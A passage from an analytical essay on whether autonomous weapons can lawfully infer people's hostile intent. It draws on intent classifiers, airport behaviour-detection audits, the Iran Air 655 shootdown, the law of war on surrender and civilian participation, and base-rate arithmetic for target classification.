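Bayizere also found that changing the site's layout cut accuracy to 69 per cent with his original features, but features that did not depend on the site's scale kept it at 90 per cent. A classifier that works well around one building may therefore need retesting before guards use it at another. Timing was also a problem, since he reports that the signs of an attack emerge only in the last five to eight seconds of the 30-second stretch.

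None of these scores shows how well a classifier would perform against an enemy trying to mislead it. Meng, Li and Ornik study one simple form of deception in *Target Prediction Under Deceptive Switching Strategies* (2025), in which an attacker heads for one of two targets and switches to the other midway. Noisy sensors can hide the switch. The researchers' program uses a model of how the attacker moves to keep updating the probability that he has switched. This method assumes that the form of deception and the two targets are known in advance.

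### A classifier that can answer "either"

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a program that first classifies an aircraft by type, using eight types, and then labels it hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. A classifier that must always choose one label will sometimes have to guess, but this program can leave the type partly undecided. For example, bombers and airliners are hard to distinguish in the paper's simulated data, so the program can output "bomber or airliner".

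It does this by assigning belief to pairs as well as to single types. Suppose that one of its classifiers gives 0.45 to bomber, 0.40 to airliner and 0.15 to everything else. The program calculates how far apart the two are, relative to their total:

α = (0.45 − 0.40) / (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 0.06

The program multiplies the belief in each type by α, which leaves about 0.03 for bomber and 0.02 for airliner. It assigns the other 0.80 to "bomber or airliner". If the classifier had instead given 0.80 to bomber and 0.05 to airliner, α would be 0.88, and bomber would keep about 0.71. The program therefore assigns most of the belief to a single type only when the evidence distinguishes between the two. It then combines the results from three classifiers and from successive seconds of flight.

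The accuracy for aircraft type was 88 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a standard way of combining the same classifiers. However, an answer of "bomber or airliner" counted as correct if the aircraft was either one, so some of the improvement may come from more lenient scoring. The ability to withhold judgement is still valuable, because a pilot who knows that the type is uncertain can look for more evidence before firing.

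The program scored 93 per cent on intention, but the labels came from rules. An aircraft counts as attacking if it is getting closer and pointing towards the observer, with a further condition for an approach from behind. An attacking fighter is labelled hostile, while a fighter that is not attacking and an airliner that appears to attack are both labelled suspicious. The classifier's inputs include both how often the aircraft met these conditions and a threat level based on its estimated type, so it had to recover the rules from most of the information they use. A plain decision tree, without the new way of combining evidence over time, also scored 93 per cent.

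The program could be uncertain whether an aircraft is a bomber or an airliner and still classify its intention as hostile. The researchers treat "bomber or airliner" as a medium threat, and their definitions place an attacking aircraft of medium threat under both "hostile" and "suspicious". Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not model deception.

### Reading hostile purpose from a person's behaviour

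A soldier at a checkpoint watches how people walk, where they look and what they do with their hands. Some of the most extensive evidence on whether such behaviour reveals hostile intent comes from American airports. From 2007, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran a programme in which officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and sent those who showed enough of these signs for extra screening. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the programme several times.

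In 2010, the GAO reported that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through airports that used the programme, on at least 23 occasions. Nobody knew whether these people had shown any of the signs, so this does not prove that the officers missed anything.

The GAO's 2013 review drew on four analyses covering more than 400 studies. They found that people who try to detect deception from behaviour do no better than chance, or only slightly better. In one analysis, they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The GAO also examined about 61,000 referrals at 49 airports over two years. Only 365, or 0.6 per cent, led to an arrest, and an arrest for something like an outstanding warrant does not show whether a passenger had planned an attack.

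The TSA pointed to a 2011 study in which its officers found high-risk passengers more often than random selection did. The GAO objected that the officers knew which passengers had been selected at random and might have treated those passengers differently. It recommended that the TSA limit funding for the programme.

By 2017, the TSA had revised its list to 36 behavioural signs and cited 178 sources for them. The GAO judged that 175 of the sources provided no valid evidence for the signs they were cited for, and that 28 of the 36 signs had no valid evidence at all. The reviews give strong reason to doubt that officers can pick out a concealed attacker by looking for nervousness. Many passengers are nervous for other reasons, and a determined attacker may be calm.

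People predict violence better when it is imminent and nobody is hiding it. In a 2004 study, Troscianko and colleagues showed 50 professional camera operators and 50 people without experience 100 scenes from British street cameras, 18 of which led to fights or vandalism. Both groups could distinguish these from similar scenes that ended peacefully, and they did about equally well. Gestures and body position were especially useful. A machine could probably learn some of the same signs, but a drunken quarrel outside a pub differs greatly from a planned attack on a checkpoint.

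There is only weak evidence that automated systems can detect concealed intentions. The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a project in which a computer-generated border guard interviewed travellers while software analysed their small facial movements. In a 2018 experiment, about 30 volunteers packed a suitcase and then lied or told the truth about it. The software judged correctly about three-quarters of the time. That is better than most people do, but the sample was tiny and the volunteers were acting on instructions. The software also looked for lies, which are a poor sign of hostile intent, because a smuggler may lie without wanting to hurt anyone and an attacker with nothing in his suitcase can answer truthfully.

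### Iran Air 655

People also misread intentions from radar data. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, which Iran used for both civilian and military flights. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, they shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

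The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded its sensor data, so investigators could compare the recordings with what the crew had reported shortly before the launch.

| | What Aegis recorded | What some of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification signal | A civilian code | A military code linked to F-14s |

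Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. An operator had left his equipment set to receive signals from the Bandar Abbas area, so the military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground there. A sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which left 27 minutes late. One officer did warn the captain that the aircraft might be commercial.

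The inquiry attributed the false reports of a descent largely to stress and to what it called "scenario fulfillment", in which crew members who expected an F-14 to attack unconsciously distorted the data to fit. It also found that the captain, who had less than four minutes to decide, had acted reasonably on the information he received. Some later analysts have suggested a different cause. The ship had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number had passed to another aircraft that was descending. A crew member who looked up the old number could therefore have reported a descent without distorting the data.

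Either way, the incident is good evidence that people can misread an aircraft's intention even when accurate data are available. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, wrote afterwards that he had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

A program that took the altitude directly from Aegis would not have reported a descent, but it might still have made the larger mistake of classifying the airliner as an attacking fighter. Flight 655 was getting closer and pointing roughly towards the ship, much like an attacking aircraft under the rules that Bhutia and colleagues use. Their simulated airliners fly at 75 to 105 metres a second and their fighters at 50 to 390. Flight 655 was flying at about 195, so its speed alone would have favoured classifying it as a fighter. However, their program was not built for ships, and it also uses the strength of the radar reflection, which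 might have helped.

The crew also treated the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility. American ships had broadcast repeated warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, found that four of the warnings were on the civilian emergency frequency. Only one of those was clear enough for the pilots to recognise at once that it was meant for them. The pilots probably did not know that a warship was threatening to shoot them down. Neither Teng and colleagues' 16 features nor AeroMIR's inputs include whether a pilot has heard a warning.

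## Where the law of war depends on what a person intends

A machine that didn't consider whether the pilots of Flight 655 had understood the warnings could have misread their silence just as the warship's crew did. Whether such a machine would break the law depends on what the rules of war require an attacker to find out. Some rules only require the attacker to identify an object, while others depend on what a person is doing, has communicated or, occasionally, knows.

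Most of these rules are in Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, reports in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) that 169 states had joined the Protocol by April 2010. The United States has not joined, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol is still an influential guide to what the text means.

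| Situation | What the attacker has to establish | Does a mental state matter? |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy tank or a soldier in uniform | What the object or person is | No |
| A building the enemy may use later | What the enemy plans to do with it | Yes, the enemy's plans |
| A civilian who joins the fighting | What the act is designed to achieve | Only in exceptional cases |
| A soldier who surrenders | Whether he has clearly expressed it | Only what he communicates |
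| A wounded soldier | Whether he can still defend himself | Rarely |
| A fake surrender | Whether he has committed a hostile act | Not for his protection, but it does for his guilt |
| Hostile intent under rules of engagement | Whether an attack is imminent | Yes, as inferred from conduct |

### Tanks, uniforms and trucks

Article 48 of the Protocol requires each side to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct its operations only against the military ones. A gun crew that identifies an enemy tank may therefore fire without knowing whether the driver is attacking, retreating or trying to desert. The crew may also fire at a soldier in enemy uniform, even one who is asleep, unless he is out of the fight or is a medic or chaplain. Heller concludes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that lawfully attacking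 such a person requires object recognition but no assessment of intent.

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, makes the same argument about tanks, jets and ammunition depots. He accepts that an anti-tank weapon might fire at a civilian construction vehicle by mistake. A better sensor might prevent that mistake, as might a commander who kept the weapon away from building sites, but a better theory of mind would not.

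The lawyer Elliot Winter divides distinction into observation, recognition and judgement. Heller cites Winter's 2020 article for the claim that machines already observe at least as well as people and now recognise objects as well too. Some of the evidence for this is thin, since it includes a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, which are rarely camouflaged or partly hidden. The division is still useful because it shows where inferring a person's mental state could become necessary. A crew that has recognised an enemy tank must still consider nearby civilians, but it does not need to make any further judgement about the driver.

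A building or ordinary vehicle can be harder to judge than a tank. Under Article 52, an object can become a military target through its nature, location, purpose or use, and the ICRC commentary takes "purpose" to mean intended future use. If the enemy plans to turn an empty school into a barracks next week, the attacker needs evidence of that plan, such as an intercepted order, because the plan can't be seen by looking at the school.

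Trabucco and Heller underestimate this difficulty in *Beyond the Ban*. They describe a civilian truck full of building supplies, parked where enemy forces are operating, and list what an attacker must recognise to avoid hitting it unlawfully: that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that its load is meant for civilian construction and is not, for example, ammunition. A camera could show most of this. But cement for a clinic looks the same as cement for a bunker, so recognising what the load is for may require knowing where the driver is going and why.

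### Civilians who join the fighting

Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The treaty doesn't define this phrase. After consulting experts from 2003 to 2008, the ICRC adopted a definition in Melzer (2009), *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. States are not obliged to follow it, but most of the debate about autonomous weapons uses its test. An act must meet three conditions:

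- It is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- The harm would follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- The act is specifically designed to cause this harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another. Lawyers call this the belligerent nexus.

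Under the guidance, the design requirement depends on the act's objective purpose, not the person's motive. A man who fires at an army patrol is participating in hostilities whether he does it for money, out of revenge or because his brother talked him into it. Heller lists other acts that qualify whatever the person's reasons, including marking targets and delivering ammunition to soldiers at the front.

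An attacker who doesn't need to know a person's motive may still need to know a good deal about the context. A civilian who uses necessary and proportionate force to defend herself against an unlawful attack is not taking part in hostilities. If a woman shoots a soldier in her doorway, her status may depend on whether he had come to search the house or to murder her family, which a recording of the shot alone would not show.

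The person's knowledge matters in exceptional cases. Melzer gives the example of a driver who doesn't know that his truck carries a remote-controlled bomb. The truck is a military target, but the driver is not directly participating in hostilities, so anyone who attacks the truck has to count his death as harm to a civilian. As in the story about Anna's torch, the right answer depends on what the person believes, and the truck would look the same on camera whether or not the driver knew about the bomb.

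Wood lists other acts that are hard to detect, such as keeping lookout, carrying supplies to a fighting unit, or directing mortar fire by mobile phone. A boy on a roof with a phone may be directing fire or talking to his mother. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat him as one. Wood suggests programming a weapon to do the same until it has conclusive evidence of participation.

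This would make the weapon less likely to kill the wrong person, but would let many real lookouts continue. An army that could not accept this would have to lower the standard of evidence, and then the weapon would have to interpret what the boy was doing. Some lawyers think the ICRC test already protects too many people. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) argues that the test gives too much weight to humanitarian concerns and too little to military necessity. A broader test would allow more attacks, but would probably be harder to reduce to a list of things a sensor can detect.

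### Surrender and wounds

Article 41 prohibits attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. A person is hors de combat if the enemy has captured him, if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or if wounds or sickness have left him unconscious or otherwise unable to defend himself. He keeps the protection only if he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. The rule covers anyone whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat.

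Under the article, a soldier has to express his intention to surrender, so one who has decided to give up remains a lawful target until he shows it. The ICRC commentary describes the usual signals. On land, a soldier lays down his weapon and raises his hands, or stops firing and comes out of shelter with a white flag. A ship's crew stops firing and lowers its flag. An aircrew waggles the plane's wings and opens the cockpit if it can.

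The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that machines will struggle to recognise surrender, because its signals vary between countries and types of unit, and the two sides may not share conventions. He concludes that recognising surrender fundamentally means recognising an intention. Heller answers that the legal test is how a soldier acts rather than what he thinks, and that a weapon would need to recognise only a limited number of behaviours. Wood adds that the surrendering soldier is responsible for making himself understood, and that some existing systems can recognise raised hands.

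Heller and Wood are right that no attacker has to discover a secret wish to surrender. But the commentary introduces its signals of surrender with "in general" and "another way", which suggests that they are examples, not a complete list. A soldier with a broken arm can't raise both hands. He might kneel, push his rifle away and shout in a language his enemies don't speak. Article 41 protects him if a reasonable observer would understand that he is surrendering, and understanding that requires working out what he is trying to communicate. A machine that checks for a fixed list of gestures might recognise most surrenders but miss this one.

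Whether a wounded soldier is protected depends mainly on whether he can defend himself. Wood emphasises that even a severe wound does not protect a soldier who keeps fighting. Applying this rule does not require knowing what the soldier is thinking, but his condition can still be hard to recognise. A sleeping soldier is a lawful target and a soldier knocked unconscious by his wounds is not, but a thermal camera may show both as a warm body lying still.

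The condition about escape can also require interpreting a person's purpose. A wounded man crawling along a trench may be looking for a medic, trying to get away or reaching for a rifle.

According to Wood, the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them when they act. An infantryman in the trench can see and hear a wounded enemy, so the law requires more of him than of a pilot overhead. Wood applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, whose duties would depend partly on their sensors and distance from the target. Article 57 limits any incentive this creates to buy weapons with poor sensors, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. A commander who chose a weapon with very poor sensors when a better one was available could still be at fault.

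### Feigned surrender

The prohibition of perfidy is the rule that depends most explicitly on mental states. Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which it defines as leading him to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that confidence. A soldier who raises a white flag to bring his enemies within range intends to exploit their false belief that the law obliges them to protect him. Other deception is lawful. For example, a commander may light campfires on an empty hill to mislead the enemy about where his troops are, because that false belief doesn't concern legal protection.

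Sparrow argues that a machine would have to distinguish real surrenders from fake ones, which is harder than recognising the signal. But the ban on faking surrender applies to the deceiver. Heller explains that a soldier facing a white flag has the simpler duty of treating the man who raised it as having surrendered, even if the soldier suspects a trick, until the man does something that shows otherwise, such as picking up his weapon again.

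Heller also points out that perfidy would have died out long ago if people were good at detecting it. A machine might even have an advantage, because it has no life to lose while it waits to see whether the man reaches for his rifle. This advantage is smaller for the gun on the guards' roof, because waiting could endanger the people it protects in the building.

### Hostile intent

Rules of engagement are a state's orders to its own forces about when they may use force. They differ between countries and missions, and are often secret. American standing rules define hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force, which can justify firing first in self-defence. Under these rules, "imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous.

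Soldiers have to infer a threat from conduct, which often means judging what someone is about to do. A driver who speeds towards a checkpoint may be attacking, but his brakes may have failed or he may not have seen the sign. The earlier the rules allow a soldier to fire on someone he fears will attack, the more he has to rely on that judgement.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, gives a hypothetical example of what happens when programmers turn hostile intent into a checklist. An automated system guarding a military base looks for people who carry weapons inside a defined perimeter and show signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings or avoiding roads. One evening, armed fighters attack a nearby village, and the villagers flee through the fields in the dark, carrying machetes to protect themselves. They keep coming after the base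 activates lights and audio warnings.

The villagers meet every condition on the list and threaten nobody. They may think the lights are meant for the fighters behind them, or they may not understand the warning. To interpret their approach correctly, the system would have to consider what they know and what they are running from. In one version of the scenario, the system fires without human approval. In the other, human sentries also judge the group hostile, so the commander approves the attack. Adding a person helps only if that person interprets the evidence better than a system applying the checklist.

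### The mother and the toy guns

*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, argues against autonomous weapons with an example that became central to the debate. A frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could identify with her fear and recognize that the children are playing. An autonomous weapon in the soldier's place might detect only a person running towards it and two armed people.

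The language models in the psychological tests inferred beliefs and intentions at least some of the time, and the tests did not require evidence that the models felt anything. This casts doubt on Human Rights Watch's argument that understanding someone's intentions may require understanding his emotions, and that only a being with emotions can do so.

The lawyer Marco Sassòli replies differently. He argues that the soldier may not fire if the guns are recognisably toys, because nobody can take a direct part in hostilities by pointing a toy. This holds even if the mother is teaching the children to hate the soldier and they sincerely want to kill him.

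Heller considers the harder case, in which the toys look exactly like real rifles. If the mother shouts something such as "put your toys down", a machine that understands her language could do better than a foreign soldier who doesn't. Heller concedes that without such a clear instruction, a human would be better at recognising that the children are playing and that she fears a terrible misunderstanding. He thinks intentions decide some cases, mostly involving direct participation, but are irrelevant in most combat.

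He may have understated how many cases depend on intention by describing some of them as recognition. In another example, Trabucco and Heller imagine women cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. They say the attacker must identify, among other things, that the women are cutting grass and not, for example, building entrenched positions. This requires interpreting the purpose of the women's behaviour, which is intention recognition, even if it may be easy in daylight with a clear view.

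Trabucco and Heller also quote the ICRC's current objection to using autonomous weapons against people, which is that protecting civilians and those out of the fight requires "conduct-, intent- and causality-related legal assessments" by humans. This is compatible with the ICRC's own guidance, under which a civilian's motive is usually irrelevant, if "intent" refers to what a surrendering soldier expresses, what an act is designed to do, or what the driver of the truck knows. It would conflict with that guidance if "intent" meant that attackers must routinely discover people's private motives.

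### Rules that need interpretation

*Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016) makes a more general argument. Suchman, an anthropologist who has spent decades studying how people use machines, observes that no military rule describes every situation in which soldiers will have to apply it. Soldiers decide how the rule applies by relying on situational awareness, their understanding of what is happening around them. A machine, in her view, needs its designers to specify unambiguously when it should act.

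The law provides no such specification. Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and Suchman argues that nobody can translate this into a recognition program. She concludes that weapons that select human targets on their own are unlawful. She excludes defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from an uncrewed device, so her argument might not cover the gun on the guards' roof when its target is clearly an attacking drone. It would apply more strongly if the gun had to decide whether to shoot the drone's operator.

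The negative definition of "civilian" is less of an obstacle than it appears, because designers can make "civilian" the default and require positive evidence, such as a uniform or an attack in progress, before the weapon fires. Wood's cautious program works this way. The claim that machines need unambiguous instructions has also weakened since 2016, because a language model can apply an instruction such as "spare anyone who is trying to surrender" without a definition of every gesture. But the model may apply it wrongly, and the altered false-belief stories show that a small change in a scene can lead to a confident error.

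Suchman's point about testing has held up better. She cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who distinguished a program that follows its specification correctly from one whose specification suits the situation. The system at Pacholska's base, for example, could follow its checklist perfectly and still kill the villagers. Simulated trials can show that a weapon does what its designers specified, but they provide much less evidence that the designers anticipated situations such as people fleeing through a field with machetes.

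### How well soldiers read intentions

Heller's strongest argument is that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier. In his version of the toy-gun story, the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die. The children are now 15-year-old boys, and there is fighting all around. To spare them, the recruit must correctly interpret the mother's expression, see that the boys are playing, infer that they are not taking part in hostilities, and lower his weapon in time.

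Heller cites experiments that make such mistakes plausible. In one series, people had to decide quickly whether to shoot men holding either guns or harmless objects, and they shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. In another, people holding a gun were more likely to think that someone else had one. When operators of the Patriot air-defence system judged whether aircraft were friendly, they gave more weight to misleading information if it appeared early in an aircraft's track. Heller also describes a 2021 American drone strike on a car in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated it blamed confirmation bias, because the military had been expecting an attack from that kind of car.

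This evidence rules out any argument that assumes soldiers usually get such cases right, but it doesn't show that machines would do better. A program trained on soldiers' past decisions could learn the same stereotypes, and the existing classifiers confuse an enemy who is testing the defences with one who is attacking. Trabucco and Heller accept that this comparison between soldiers and machines is missing, and propose breaking each rule into tasks and testing people and machines on the same tasks. For the hardest cases, such a study would also need reliable information about what the people in the scene intended.

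### Whose mistake it is

Wood argues that a weapon that sometimes misidentifies civilians can still be lawful, and may be the only lawful choice. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. Destroying it would be important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers and between three and five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Since attackers must minimise harm to civilians, Wood concludes that the commander would have to use the drone.

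Wood argues that only people carry out attacks in the legal sense. The commander directs both the bomb and the drone at the same building, expecting some civilians to die. One might object that the bomb kills a cleaner incidentally, while the drone selects her and shoots her, but Wood answers that the drone merely executes a process.

If the numbers are right, this is a good reason to prefer the drone to the bomb. But the drone, unlike the bomb, encounters people who have time to surrender. Wood expects it to kill every soldier inside because it recognises their uniforms. That would include any soldier who puts his hands up, whom Article 41 protects. The example supports Wood's conclusion only if the drone can also recognise surrender, which he doesn't include among its abilities.

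Pacholska describes a disagreement among lawyers over whether attacking civilians by an honest and reasonable mistake violates the rule of distinction. Some think it does, because the rule is objective. Others think that "directing" an attack at civilians implies intending to attack them, so a mistaken attacker may not have broken the rule. She finds modest support for the second view, including a 2005 decision by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission.

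If that view is correct, the lawfulness of shooting the villagers could depend on what somebody believed about them. But if a machine fired without human approval, perhaps nobody formed a belief about these particular people. A court would then have to ask what the commander who activated the system knew about its errors and about who was likely to be nearby.

### Surrendering to a machine

Soldiers in Ukraine have already surrendered to drones and ground robots, but people were operating those machines. In late 2022, the Ukrainian military published instructions telling Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone and follow it to Ukrainian positions. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier alone in a trench used gestures to plead with the operators of the drone above him. They dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he did. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade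 announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and robots. After an explosive robot hit their shelter and another approached, the survivors reportedly held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender.

These accounts come mainly from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in encouraging surrenders, and they don't cover failed attempts. They are still good evidence that soldiers can surrender to a machine when somebody is watching through its camera. They also show that real signals can differ from the ones in the ICRC commentary. The soldier near Bakhmut was pleading, and the operators had to understand that he wanted to surrender but didn't know how to do so to a drone, which is why they sent the note.

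Without an operator, a weapon would have to do several things that people did in these cases:

- It would have to notice an improvised signal and stop an attack that had already begun.
- It would have to let the soldier know that it had understood, or he might run or start fighting again.
- It would have to keep track of him on the way to captivity and prevent other weapons from attacking him.
- It would have to distinguish an attempt to escape from a dive for cover when someone else opened fire.

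The journey matters legally because a soldier who has laid down his arms doesn't become a prisoner of war until he is in the enemy's power. According to a commentary reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, the protection for people who are hors de combat covers this interval. The interval may be much longer when a man has to walk behind a drone across open ground than when he surrenders to soldiers a few metres away.

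In *The Combatant's Stance*, the law professor Ohlin (2016) asks the reverse question, whether a soldier has to attribute a mind to the machine. He imagines an autonomous weapon that behaves so much like a human fighter that an enemy at a distance can't tell the difference. The enemy can't inspect its program, so to predict what it will do, he has to treat it as if it wanted to win, believed certain things about where he was, and followed certain rules. He may also have to decide whether to surrender to it and hope that it respects the prohibition on killing people who have surrendered.

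Ohlin calls this attitude the combatant's stance. He defends it as the only practical way to predict what such a weapon will do, and it doesn't require believing that the machine is conscious or morally responsible. Within those limits, the argument is convincing and fits the logic of inverse planning.

The argument doesn't extend to simpler weapons, and a soldier may not be able to tell which kind he is facing. The man near Bakhmut correctly assumed that somebody could see him and might show mercy. If the aircraft had been homing on his body heat and unable to recognise a surrender, standing up with his hands raised would only have made him easier to hit.

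## What the evidence implies for delegating lethal decisions

A machine that judges people correctly 95 per cent of the time can still be wrong about most of the people it picks as targets. Suppose 1,000 people walk past a weapon's camera in a town, of whom 20 are hostile and 980 are harmless. A classifier that is 95 per cent accurate for each group would flag 19 of the hostile people and 49 of the harmless ones. Only 19 of the 68 people flagged, or about 28 per cent, would be hostile.

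This is Bayes' rule again. If h is the share of people who are hostile, then:

share of flagged people who are hostile = 0.95h / (0.95h + 0.05(1 − h))

The table applies the formula to 10,000 people. The classifier is the same in every row.

| Share who are hostile | Hostile people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Flagged people who are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
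| 1 in 10 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1 in 50 | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 in 500 | 19 | 499 | 4% |

Even if the classifier flagged every hostile person in the town, the share of flagged people who are hostile would rise only from 28 to 29 per cent. To raise that share to 95 per cent, the developers would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 20 harmless people to about 1 in 1,000.

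A second look at each flagged person would raise the figure to 88 per cent if its errors were independent of those in the first. Usually, though, the errors would be related. For example, Pacholska's villagers, fleeing through the fields with machetes, would look as threatening in the second image as in the first.

A test score can't show how often a weapon would attack lawfully. Chen and colleagues tested their drone classifiers on equal numbers of five intentions, so one flight in five was a strike. Around a real building, the share might be one in a thousand, then rise sharply on the first day of a war. An attack can also be unlawful even when the target is correctly identified. For example, an enemy fighter might have just put his hands up, or attacking him might kill a disproportionate number of bystanders.

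### Four tasks

Tasks differ greatly in how much a weapon must infer about people's beliefs and intentions, and in how much of that a commander can settle in advance by limiting where the weapon operates, for how long, and against what.

| Task | Inference about a mind | What a human can settle beforehand | What remains for the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping an incoming missile | None | Nearly everything, by closing the airspace and specifying speeds and flight paths | Detecting the missile, forecasting its path, and hitting it |
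| Attacking vehicles where there are no civilians | Little, unless the crew surrenders | Most of it, for a short time and for tanks rather than trucks | Recognising the vehicle, and noticing a surrender or a new arrival |
| Attacking people in a town | Whether someone is taking part in the fighting or giving up | Very little | Almost every judgement about who is a lawful target |
| Answering apparent hostile intent at a checkpoint | What a driver is about to do, and whether he understood the warning | Where and when, but not whom | The judgement about intent, in a few seconds |

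A missile has no intentions, so anyone in its path may stop it without asking why it was launched. The danger is mistaking something else for a missile. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that campaign. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that with so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even very unlikely failures could produce such incidents. A reliable identification signal might have saved the Tornado, but giving the weapon a better theory of mind would have made no difference.

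Whether a commander can determine a vehicle's purpose in advance depends largely on its type. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that become targets through their use. Its example of the second kind is a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A tank doesn't change in this way, so a commander who restricts a weapon to tanks has settled the question of purpose for as long as the weapon is active.

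A commander who releases a loitering weapon over an area known to be free of civilians cannot be sure who will arrive later. If a civilian vehicle strays into the area once every ten hours on average, at random times, the chance that at least one arrives is about 10 per cent in the first hour but 45 per cent over six hours. The commander's information becomes less reliable the longer the weapon loiters. The weapon may also attack people who are surrendering. If it recognises only a tank, it will still attack when the crew climb out with their hands raised.

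In a town, the facts that decide whether someone is a lawful target mostly appear after a commander has activated the weapon. For example, a boy on a roof may start directing mortar fire, or a wounded man may drop his rifle. The commander can restrict the weapon to a smaller area and a shorter mission, which limits how many people it might wrongly attack but doesn't identify which people there are fighting. He could instead choose the target himself by picking one fighter for the weapon to follow, but the weapon would still have to detect whether that man surrenders before it attacks.

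The checkpoint is the hardest of the four cases, because what makes someone a target there is their intention. Soldiers do badly at it too. In 2010 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, said that his troops had shot an amazing number of people at checkpoints and around convoys, and that to his knowledge none had proved to be a threat. That is roughly the result to expect from the bottom row of the first table when nearly every driver is harmless.

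Changing the checkpoint may help more than changing the classifier. Suppose 1 driver in 1,000 is an attacker. If 5 per cent of harmless drivers and 95 per cent of attackers speed past a warning sign, only about 2 per cent of those who speed past it are attackers. Now suppose the guards add a bend, a floodlit barrier and a sign in the local language, and only 1 harmless driver in 10,000 would still drive through, while attackers still would. About 90 per cent of the drivers who came through would then be attackers. These changes give drivers somewhere to stop and make it very unlikely that a driver hasn't understood the warning, so the guards no longer have to guess what he believes.

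### Banning weapons that target people

The Red Cross wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. Of the four tasks, this would permit the missile defence and the attack on tanks, and rule out the other two. The proposed ban covers any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, wording close to the definition in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That treaty also did not ban anti-vehicle mines.

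The ICRC's main argument is that such weapons would create a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers in almost any realistic battle it can imagine. Another of its papers, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), adds that the users of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Human Rights Watch supports the same prohibition, and its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) cites algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity.

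A ban on targeting people would let a machine kill four soldiers inside a tank but not a soldier standing beside it. This distinction makes sense as a way to limit errors, even though it looks morally arbitrary, because a tank is much better evidence of a lawful target than the outline of a human body is, and few civilians drive tanks.

Critics can also point to cases that the ban would cover for no good reason. A weapon could recognise uniformed infantry crossing an empty desert without inferring much about their beliefs or intentions. In Wood's command centre case, the alternative to an error-prone drone was a bomb that would kill everyone inside. If the ban pushed armies back towards bombs in such cases, more civilians could die.

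These cases are real but fairly rare, and a rule has to work for armies that will stretch it. They would soon apply an exception for empty deserts to places that somebody only claimed were empty. The exception also would not address the ICRC's arguments that governments would use anti-personnel weapons for policing, where the law permits force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

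### Restricting where the weapons fight

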